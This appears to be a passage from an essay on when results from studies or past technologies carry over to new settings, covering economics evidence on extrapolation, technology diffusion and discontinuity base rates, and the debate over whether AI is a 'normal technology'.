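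Here Y is a pupil's test score, X is the amount of schooling, W is the amount of extra tutoring, v covers other causes, and c is a constant. Another unit of schooling raises the score by b + gW, so g measures how much each unit of tutoring adds to the effect of schooling. Suppose b is 2 and g is 3. If pupils in the study get one unit of tutoring on average, the average effect is 5 points. If pupils in the target get two, reweighting predicts 8 points. But if other children in the target look down on pupils who need tutoring, and this damages those pupils' confidence, g could be −1 there. The true effect would then be zero.

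To find g in the target, researchers would have to learn how the effect of schooling varies with tutoring there. The most reliable way is an experiment that changes both schooling and tutoring, but this would measure the effect of schooling directly and make the original study unnecessary.

In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) makes a similar objection to Pearl and Bareinboim's causal diagrams. He thinks researchers will rarely know enough to say that one diagram fits both populations, and that if they did, they could often work out the effect without the study. The second claim seems too strong. In the earlier example of Los Angeles and New York, someone could know the whole diagram and the age of every New Yorker without knowing how much the treatment helps anyone, because a diagram doesn't show how large the effects are. The trial in Los Angeles measures that. His objection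 is stronger against the assumption that the treatment helps people of the same age equally in both cities, since checking this could require a trial in New York.

In the same paper, Khosrowi proposes four conditions for a successful extrapolation:

- **Informativeness:** It reaches the kind of conclusion about the target that the user wanted.
- **Justification:** The evidence and assumptions support this conclusion well enough, given what is at stake.
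- **Accuracy:** The conclusion is close enough to the truth.
- **Relevance:** The original study still makes enough difference to the conclusion.

Nobody can check accuracy until the outcome is known. But researchers can often predict that a method will fail the relevance condition, because it requires so much knowledge of the target.

Khosrowi prefers to call the problem a bind, because the reasoning is often not strictly circular, and he stresses that a study can be more or less redundant. A study can matter by changing the conclusion or by changing how confident we should be in it. Suppose officials will adopt a programme if they are at least 80% sure it will help. If local surveys make them 50% sure and a trial elsewhere raises this to 85%, they will adopt the programme because of the trial. If the surveys alone make them 85% sure, they will adopt it without the trial, though the trial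 might still raise their confidence to 95%.

More precise forecasts usually need more evidence about the target, which leaves less for the original study to add. Khosrowi sees this as a problem for organisations that collect trial results so that officials elsewhere can use them. It matters less to a forecaster, who can use the local evidence instead if it is good enough. Forecasters have a harder problem when they have too little local evidence either to predict the effect directly or to show that the study applies.

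### Whose job it is to find the evidence

One defence of the formal theories is that a theory of extrapolation only has to state the conditions under which an inference is valid. On this view, finding out whether a particular case meets those conditions is a separate, empirical task, and there is no reason to expect one theory to do both. Khosrowi attributes a similar view to Alexandre Marcellesi (2015).

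Khosrowi replies that the problem would remain even if the evidence were easy to collect. If a theory requires so much information about the target that the original study becomes redundant, he thinks the theory is at fault. But whether the study becomes redundant depends on what information is missing. Marcellesi's division of labour is reasonable when researchers need something like New York's age distribution, which they can look up without learning the effect of the treatment. It is less helpful when they would have to measure that effect to find out whether the theory's conditions hold.

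Julian Reiss proposes dropping the question of external validity almost entirely. In *Against External Validity* (2019), he argues that the question encourages poor reasoning about evidence, because people start with an experimental result and ask how far it extends. He thinks they should start with a claim about the target and ask what evidence it needs. An experiment done elsewhere might be part of that evidence, but it has no special status.

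This is a natural way to think about the aflatoxin case. The claim was that aflatoxins cause liver cancer in people, and the evidence included cancer rates among exposed people, mutations in human cells and experiments on rats. If the human evidence had been conclusive, it would not have mattered that the rat experiments were redundant. Reiss's approach therefore seems better suited to forecasting, since a forecaster has no stake in whether a particular study stays relevant. But someone who starts with a claim about the target may still find that most of the available evidence comes from other settings.

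### Targets that have never met the change

When researchers studied aflatoxins, people had already been exposed to them and some had developed cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, because it asks whether a suspected cause produced an effect already observed. Predictive extrapolation asks what a change will do where it has not yet happened. Comparative process tracing is much harder to use for predictive extrapolation, particularly if researchers rely on statistical records from the target.

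Khosrowi gives the example of bed nets treated with insecticide. Suppose free nets reduced malaria in one population. They work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. If nobody in the target population has ever had a net, its records can't show whether people there would hang them, or how much malaria would fall if they did. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because none would include a household with a net. Handing out nets would provide the missing data, but would also measure the effect directly. Records of a similar past programme could help, but only if people would respond to both programmes for the same reasons.

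Researchers can still test parts of the mechanism separately. They could catch mosquitoes in the target area and see whether the insecticide kills them, much as cancer researchers exposed human cells to aflatoxin in a dish. They could ask residents what they would do with a free net, and ask local experts about customs that might affect its use. But residents may overestimate how carefully they would follow instructions, or give whatever answer they think will get them a net. They may also fail to predict less obvious effects, such as whether treating children for worms would improve their schoolwork. Khosrowi suggests using several sources and asking people about their neighbours' behaviour as well as their own.

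Interviews can give researchers some reason to think that people would use the nets as intended, but they are unlikely to show how much malaria would fall. The original trial remains relevant because it can help researchers estimate that. Combining the two is probably the best way out of the circle when the target setting exists but the intervention has never been tried there.

Researchers can also look for an intermediate step that they can observe before the change happens. Weinberger (2015), in *Causal Inference Across Populations*, considers whether giving former prisoners jobs makes them less likely to reoffend. If jobs help by giving people money, researchers can check wages in a new city before any programme starts there. Low wages would be a reason to expect a smaller effect. But jobs also reduce free time, which may change the effect of the money. Extra money might reduce crime among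 busy people but lead to more drug use among people with a lot of free time, so checking wages removes only one source of uncertainty.

A change can also make evidence collected before it outdated. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, both landowners and labourers benefited. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the next crop, and they found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire workers. Labourers lost wages, and landowners had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had once secured their supply of labour. An accurate study of the village before the project would have described a relationship between rich and poor that the project then undermined.

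If the target does not exist yet, even fewer methods are available. Reweighting requires a guess about who or what the target will contain, and process tracing has no stages to compare. Researchers can interview future members only if those people can already be identified. They can test any parts that already exist, but not how those parts will interact.

Researchers can also ask whether an effect has appeared in widely different settings. Francesco Guala, in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's method the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may not need it. Research on heart disease may be an example. Feeding rabbits cholesterol damaged their arteries, and similar results in several other species made it less likely that the effect was peculiar to rabbits. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes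 this as robustness reasoning. The results gave researchers some reason to expect the same effect in humans before the mechanism was understood in detail.

Exceptions can be useful too, if researchers can explain them. Compactin, the first statin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company developing it nearly gave up on the drug. Akira Endo and his colleagues then found that rats' livers compensated by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. This suggested that compactin would work in species that don't compensate this way, and it did in dogs and monkeys. Researchers could then check whether a new species' liver compensated as rats' livers did, which was more useful than counting the species in which the drug had worked.

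Robustness reasoning needs no data from the target, so it is one of the few methods that can be used before the target exists. But its reliability depends on how varied the settings are. Researchers tested TGN1412 on two species of monkey, but these were too alike to reveal the danger to people. A new target may likewise differ from every earlier setting in a way nobody has thought to examine. Past results are then probably most useful in the role LaFollette and Shanks allow animal experiments, as a source of hypotheses, which can be tested once the target exists.

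## How often measured effects have carried over

Several economists have tested extrapolation by using results from some settings to predict results already measured in others. Their findings matter to anyone who can't trace the mechanisms in a target setting, because if effects usually carried over, it would be reasonable to rely on them without knowing much about the target.

### One evaluation as a guide to the next

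In 2012 the economist Eva Vivalt founded AidGrade, a non-profit that collects impact evaluations, which are studies of what a programme caused. Her data cover 635 evaluations, including 474 randomised trials, of 20 types of development programme. She compared studies of the same type of programme and the same outcome, such as studies of how conditional cash payments affect school enrolment.

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that effects varied a great deal within these groups. In slides for a talk, Vivalt reported that a prediction about another study would have the right sign 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and that the typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. *Generalisability*, a chapter of teaching notes on trial design, gives 61% and about 2.5 times for the same work.

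How often an effect's sign carries over is related to the size of the error. For example, if effects followed a bell curve whose standard deviation was 2.15 times its average, about 68% of them would have the same sign as the average.

Some of this variation is sampling error, because small studies of identical effects will differ by chance. Vivalt therefore prefers τ², the variance of the true effects, which excludes sampling error. Suppose a programme raises enrolment by 5 percentage points on average, and study results have a standard deviation of 5 points. About 16% of results would then be negative. But if sampling error has a standard deviation of 4 points, the true effects have a standard deviation, τ, of √(25 − 16) = 3 points, and the programme lowers enrolment in only about 5% of places.

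Statistical significance is a worse guide to whether a result carried over, because small studies can miss real effects. An early draft of *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* reported that after a positive and significant result, the next one had a 61% chance of being insignificant. But if studies are so small that they detect a real effect only half the time, about half of them will come out insignificant even when the effect is the same everywhere.

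Past results were somewhat predictive. In a World Bank blog post about an early version of the work, Vivalt left out each study in turn and predicted its result from the others in its group. When the others' average was one point higher, the omitted result tended to be 0.6 to 0.7 points higher. A forecaster using those averages should have expected programmes to differ less than the past results suggested.

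### Who runs the programme

Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations (NGOs), even after allowing for study size. Governments may choose different programmes or work in harder places, so this doesn't show that they run programmes badly. A trial in Kenya avoided that problem by randomly assigning who would run the programme.

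*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of contract teachers, whom schools hire for a fixed term, at lower pay than civil servants and without their job security. Earlier trials in western Kenya and India had found that contract teachers raised test scores. The new trial covered 192 schools in all eight provinces. The government managed the programme in 64 schools and the NGO World Vision Kenya in another 64, both offering the same contracts. The remaining 64 schools received no contract teacher.

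The estimated effects, in standard deviations of test scores, depend on how researchers allow for differences between schools before the trial:

| | No adjustment | Adjusted for schools' earlier scores | Adjusted for all fixed differences between schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Government | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Gap | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted estimates, which suggest that the programme worked under the NGO and did nothing under the government. Pupils in the government's schools had scored higher before the trial began, so similar scores at the end meant they had gained less. The researchers checked the random draw and the test data, found no serious fault in either, and concluded that the higher starting scores were due to chance. Adjusting for them is reasonable, but almost the whole gap between the NGO and government results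 depends on this adjustment, so the result is less secure than one that also appears in the raw scores.

Differences between the teachers themselves explained little of the gap. A more likely cause is a political dispute. Four months into the trial, the education ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and the government made them permanent in September 2011. The programme was supposed to work partly because teachers could lose their jobs if they performed badly. Surveys of the teachers suggest the dispute weakened this incentive in the government's schools but not in the NGO's. The government also paid its teachers later and made fewer monitoring visits, though only late pay was associated with smaller gains in scores. Bold and colleagues call their findings about the dispute tentative.

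If they are right, the missing support factor was the teachers' belief that keeping the job depended on how well they taught, which a government as well as an NGO could in principle create. In the government's schools, scores rose by about 0.5 standard deviations where it hired teachers centrally, paid them more and trained parents' committees to oversee them, but only four schools had this combination. The national programme left out the training. As with smaller classes in California, expanding the programme also changed the conditions it depended on, here by provoking the union.

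### Why early sites overstated later ones

Effects can shrink even when the same company runs nearly the same programme everywhere. The American company Opower sends households a two-page letter that compares their energy use with that of 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and suggests ways to use less. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) used the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101.

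Households saved electricity in all 111 trials, between 0.50% and 2.63% of their use in the first year. The sign of the effect therefore carried over every time, far more often than Vivalt found, probably in part because the letters varied so little. But the savings shrank from about 1.7% in the first ten trials to an average of 1.26% in the later ones. An even earlier experiment, which hung similar messages on about 300 doors in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those in the first ten trials.

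Allcott attributes much of the decline to the order in which utilities joined. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more to the letters. For-profit utilities, whose customers responded less, tended to wait until the programme had succeeded elsewhere and the rules on saving energy had become stricter. Utilities also tended to start with the households that used the most electricity and so had the most to cut. Each group of customers that a utility added later saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

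Allcott calls this site selection bias. It resembles the problem with comparing volunteers and non-volunteers in the reading programme, except that here the utilities volunteered. It was reasonable for them to begin where the programme would help most.

The same thing can happen in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at those hospitals.

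A programme's effect may sometimes be smaller at early sites than at later ones. An organisation that likes to try new ideas may already run several similar programmes, leaving less for another one to improve. A forecaster who knows only that the early sites volunteered can therefore suspect a bias but cannot tell its direction.

### How error grew with the difference between settings

Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so those whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Chance largely decides the sex of each child, which makes this a natural experiment. It happens in every country, so it can show how differences between places matter when nobody chooses where to run the experiment.

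Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2019), in *From Local to Global*, used 142 census samples from 61 countries, covering almost 12 million mothers, to measure how the sex of a mother's first two children affects whether she has more. Having two of the same sex raised the share of mothers who had more than two by about 4 percentage points on average. The effect was small or absent in sub-Saharan Africa and larger in richer countries with more educated mothers.

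They then used each sample to predict the effect in every other sample. When two samples had similar levels of education or income, the errors averaged roughly zero. A difference of one standard deviation in either typically produced an error of 5 to 10 points, which is larger than the effect itself. Physical distance mattered much less, and they found no clear relationship between distance and error below about 10,000 kilometres.

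Which differences mattered also depended on the outcome. When the researchers considered all the characteristics together, differences in fertility rates and mothers' ages best predicted errors in predictions about having more children. For a second outcome, whether the mother had a job, differences in the share of women in work mattered most. Two countries could therefore be similar enough for one of these predictions but not the other, which supports Cartwright and Hardie's complaint that asking whether two places are similar is too vague.

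### Adjusting for measured differences

Allcott tried two ways of adjusting the first ten Opower trials for differences between places, but neither helped much. Reweighting the households to resemble those at later sites, much as the transport formula reweighted Los Angeles to match New York, predicted savings of about 1.67%. The true figure was 1.26%, so this was hardly better than no adjustment. The other method estimated how savings varied with each household characteristic and predicted 1.92%, which was even further off.

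The second prediction rose mainly because of electric heating. In the first ten trials, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes. They made up 12% of households in those trials and 36% at the later sites, so the method added about 0.24 percentage points to the prediction. Adjusting for heating was sensible, but the later sites also differed in ways that the household data did not capture, and those differences reduced the savings. In a causal diagram, a selection node would point to something the method had not adjusted for. The predictions for individual sites were not correlated with the results.

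Facts about the utilities and the areas they served were more useful than facts about households, but they explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites. *From Local to Global* similarly found that country-level facts, such as income per person and women's employment, reduced prediction errors much more than facts about individual mothers. The individual facts didn't seem to help at all in predicting whether mothers worked. Researchers who reweight a trial by age and education alone may therefore be adjusting for the wrong things.

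Vivalt's findings are somewhat more encouraging, since accounting for the studies' characteristics could appreciably reduce the unexplained variation. But explaining variation among existing results is easier than predicting a new one. The characteristics Allcott examined also explained part of the variation, yet he warns that even 111 trials may give a biased forecast for the whole country.

A good study from elsewhere can predict an effect more accurately than weak local evidence. Allcott also estimated savings without using the control groups, for example by comparing households' electricity use before and after the letters arrived. These estimates were less accurate than predictions from randomised trials at other sites. A simple before-and-after comparison measures the effect of the letters together with the effects of anything else that changed over the same period.

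### Whether more sites helped

More study sites helped, but it mattered how researchers chose and used them. Dehejia and colleagues imagined a forecaster who predicts each new census sample from those of earlier years. When the forecaster used the earlier sample that a statistical model judged the best match, the average error ranged from −5 to 8 points in the early years. From 1985, when 54 samples were available, it stayed between −3 and 2 points. They conclude that reliable predictions required at least fifty samples. Averaging all the earlier samples did much worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Dehejia and colleagues (2015) found that the error from this kind of naive extrapolation did not steadily approach zero as evidence accumulated.

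The simple rule of using the nearest country, or the same country at an earlier date, also worked fairly well when there were many samples to choose from, but it was less reliable when there were few.

Allcott's results show that a long record can mislead when its cases weren't chosen at random. A fairly small random sample of Opower sites would have given a good estimate of the average effect across all 111. When sites were added in the order they joined, the estimate stayed too high until all but the last 10 to 30 were included. Adjusting for the utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. With more sites, it helped a good deal, but random selection still did better.

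Even with well-chosen sites, there is a limit to how precise a forecast for one new place can be. The variance of the error has two parts:

variance of the error = variance between places + variance of the estimate

The first part is the variation in true effects that the known characteristics leave unexplained, much like Vivalt's τ². The second comes from limited data. If the standard deviations are 4 points for the first and 3 for the second, the overall standard deviation is √(16 + 9) = 5 points. Unlimited data of the same kind would reduce it only to 4 points. To reduce it further, researchers would have to learn more about why places differ.

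In the census data, differences between places always accounted for the larger part of the variation. The researchers calculated ranges meant to contain the effect in a new sample 95% of the time, and the ranges almost always did. But even with more than 100 earlier samples, they were too wide to show whether the effect would be above zero, so finding out would still have required a new study.

If a forecaster can run only one study, somewhere typical is probably the best place for it. The sample that best predicted all the others came from the United States in 1980, which was in the middle of the range on the characteristics that mattered. If many studies already exist, the forecaster will learn more about how effects vary by running a new one in an unusual place.

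All these tests concern effects on people, and all but the census study concern programmes that somebody chose to run. They do not show how often a bare frequency, such as the time a technology takes to spread, carries over from one kind of technology to another. A frequency can change even when the effect behind it does not, as the pass rates in the two towns showed. The census study was also unusual because all its samples measured the same effect in nearly the same way. It would be hard to find fifty earlier technologies whose histories are as easy to compare.

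## The causes behind the historical record of technologies

Forecasts about AI often rely on three patterns in the history of technology. New technologies have spread slowly, their performance has rarely jumped, and people have mostly managed to contain or correct the harm these technologies did. Each pattern is a technology base rate, and we need some idea of what caused it before we can use it to support a forecast about AI.

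### How long technologies took to spread

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention. In a draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the average at 47 years with a standard deviation of 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any single technology.

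In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Newer technologies mostly had shorter lags, though solar power is an exception.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
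| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues also fitted a trend to these lags. If D is the lag in years, their equation for all countries is:

ln D = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology invented in 2022, this gives a lag of about 8 years. Their separate equation for technologies invented after 1990 gives less than 2 years, but it is based on three generations of mobile network, and the data for those count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. The reference class problem therefore arises again, because the same dataset gives a lag of 41 years, about 8 years or less than 2 years, depending on which past technologies we count.

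These lags also measure only how long a technology took to arrive in a country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them.

The economic historian Paul David's work on the electric motor shows how long a new technology can take to raise productivity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, as the History News Network recounts. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Steam-powered factories had many floors stacked around a single huge engine, whose belts drove every machine at the same speed.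 Replacing that engine with one large motor saved little. The bigger gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and arranged the factory around the work, which often meant a new building. American manufacturing productivity surged after the First World War, about forty years after the first generating stations, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the surge to this new kind of factory.

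Two causes probably explain most of the delay. One is that people choose whether to adopt a technology, and adopting it costs them something. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a supplier introduces a new production method once the expected profits cover a fixed cost. That cost falls as the method drops further behind the best one available, so waiting can be more profitable. When the economy grows steadily, the lag is proportional to ln(1 + b), where b measures the barriers to adoption. There is no lag when b is zero, and raising b from 1 to 3 doubles the lag.

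The other cause is that a technology may need complementary investment and reorganisation before it is worth much, as the motor did. Both causes depend on support factors. The first requires adoption to be expensive enough to be worth putting off, and the second requires reorganisation that only people can do, at the speed people work.

### How often performance jumped

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), Katja Grace and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's output has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. If a new model reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the model is 95 years early.

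AI Impacts researchers found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace, and 12 of the 38 trends they studied (32%) contained at least one such jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the average rate as about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance in a decade. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, 12 of 50 technologies had a big jump, and perhaps a third of those 12, or 8% of all 50, would meet the AI Impacts standard. Rare jumps can still matter a great deal, and they account for about 14% of all progress in the AI Impacts data.

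Grace's case studies suggest why jumps happen. Some jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Nuclear weapons combined a newly discovered physical process with a budget of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Other jumps happened because somebody pushed one feature much further than anyone had thought worthwhile. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its holds.

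Smooth progress therefore seems to need many people working steadily to improve the same thing, with no threshold close by, no new physics and no sudden rise in spending. The survey's two AI trends were smooth, but the image recognition data ended in 2012 and the chess data in 2018.

A jump on one measure can also have little practical value. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of short messages about 2,000 years ahead of trend. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and it failed after about a month. Still, jumps often marked the start of faster progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a jump, so a forecaster who sees a jump has some reason to stop relying on the old growth rate.

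### Harms that people contained or corrected

The record of harms is harder to quantify, because there is no agreed list of harms and no agreed rule for when one counts as corrected. Individual cases are easy to find. A boiler explosion killed six people on the *Great Eastern*'s maiden voyage, but the engineers let off the steam and slowed the engines, and the ship stayed in service for years. More recently, hospitals used a tool from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on AI forecasts, quotes the finding that the tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, and its failure was discovered because hospitals could compare its alerts with what happened to their patients.

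Such cases seem to have three causes. A device does only what its operators start, so they can usually end the harm by switching it off. Failures tend to be visible and local, so people can trace them to their source before they spread. Lawmakers and engineers also have time to respond before the next failure, or before a small failure becomes large.

The record is worse where a cause was missing. Nobody could see the damage that CFCs, the gases in fridges and spray cans, were doing to the ozone layer. Chemists warned of it in 1974, but governments didn't agree to cut production until 1987. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. There was almost no time to respond to nuclear weapons, because the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. Harm is therefore contained partly because jumps are rare, so a forecaster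 shouldn't treat the base rates of containment and jumps as independent.

No technology has caused human extinction, but this record may look stronger than it is, because humans could only have compiled it if they had survived. If we ignored this and applied Laplace's rule to the 31 technologies that Fink and colleagues studied, we would put the chance of extinction from the next one at 1/33, or 3%.

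Suppose each major technology carries a 0.1% risk of human extinction in one possible world and a 5% risk in another. The chance of surviving 31 technologies is 97% in the first world and 20% in the second, but anyone who checks the record in either world will find no extinctions. Philosophers disagree about whether our own survival is evidence that we live in the safer world. Either way, the count of zero extinctions adds no evidence beyond the fact that we are here. Records of smaller disasters are more useful because many people survive to document them.

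### The normal-technology argument

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known case for applying this history to AI, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Their argument about speed has roughly four premises:

1. A new AI capability changes society only after people turn it into products, decide to use them, and adapt their work, organisations and laws.
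2. Each of these stages has a speed limit, such as safety testing, regulation or the time people take to learn, and better AI does not remove most of these limits.
3. Developers need feedback from real use to improve AI, so slow adoption also slows invention.
4. People will keep control of AI, partly because poorly controlled AI is bad for business and partly because they can and should choose to.

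They conclude that transformative effects will take decades, which they offer as the median outcome and not a certainty.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and the last stage might be software tailored to each person. For the third premise, *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took around two decades because developers had to test each version on real roads.

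Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects capabilities to their effects, and admit that many readers will find this almost tautological. I think they are right about the chain, but a chain of four stages could take four years or forty. The estimate of "decades" depends on the barriers being about as high for AI as they were for earlier technologies, a factual claim that could be false.

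*AI is not normal technology* objects to inferring from AI's gradual impacts that it belongs with past technologies. That inference would be weak by itself, since very different processes can all start slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor also name the causes of the delay, so the better question is whether those causes still operate.

The fourth premise is partly a recommendation. *Lab vs. Life* reduces its argument to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI that is general and intelligent enough to break the pattern, and a choice to keep people in the loop. History can support the prediction, but it can't guarantee that people will make that choice.

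Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at many real-world tasks. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because much about these events is unpredictable. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on a range of questions. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

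### The restatement of November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), when they founded a research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology itself will, but they give no number of years in their four main theses.

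Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Many people end their analysis there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether testing could be made faster, for instance by doing some of it on computers.

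This makes the historical record harder to use. If institutions are the bottleneck and people set out to reform them, past delays may no longer apply, much as the Phillips curve stopped being reliable once governments tried to exploit it. Anyone who forecasts slow spread then also has to forecast how well the reforms will work.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The 2025 guide had treated this as a side issue, though it acknowledged that such automation would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. They see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where a computer can check success, on which AI has improved rapidly. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

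### How quickly people took up AI

ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor object in their guide that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and that the number had apparently only doubled a year later. Growth then picked up. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly active users in October 2025 (Tech.eu, 2025, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*). Less than four years after the release, OpenAI (2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all, or about one person in seven.

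The usual barriers were mostly missing because people already had phones and internet connections and could try a chatbot for free. In Comin and Hobijn's terms, b was close to zero for a casual user. According to the guide, new capabilities now reach people instantly, but this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. That looks like an underestimate for uptake alone.

Access to a technology doesn't imply heavy use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, equivalent to saving a quarter of those hours. These figures are more than two years old, and use has grown a lot since.

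Some barriers to heavier use can also fall quickly. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. The slow uptake had looked like a matter of habit, but it was largely due to users having to pick the model from a menu.

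### What happened to output

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work is a good place to look for its effects on output. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple model shows how one slow stage could produce such a gap. Suppose that coding makes up a share s of the work behind a release, that AI makes coding k times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by:

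1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If k is 2.8 and releases rise by 30%, s is about 0.36. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56% unless people also sped up the other work, such as deciding what to build and checking it. The real figures may have other explanations. The 180% is the top of a range, and developers may be putting more into each release or writing code that nobody needs.

National figures show no surge in productivity so far. Output per hour rose over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), but the increase was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This fits the history of the electric motor, but it is weak evidence about future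 gains. A gain of half a percentage point would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes, and national statistics would have looked much the same shortly before electrification raised productivity.

Evidence from inside an AI company is more telling, because its staff have the best models, know how to use them and have strong reasons to use them. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini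 releases*).

The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a share of code changes doesn't measure the share of work done. But the historical delays depended on people having to do the reorganising themselves, and the 88% is relevant to whether that still holds. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure the job around them. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, so if AI systems come to do most of the reorganising without human help, the forty years that electrification took will be a poor guide to how long AI takes to raise output.

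## Whether those causes hold for AI systems that act as agents

An electric motor runs the same way whether or not it makes the factory money. Many AI systems now browse websites, run software and send messages on someone's behalf, and they often try another approach when the first fails. Few devices in the historical record did anything like this, so past frequencies could be a worse guide to AI, though in some cases they could be a better one.

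### What makes a system an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably charge something else if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

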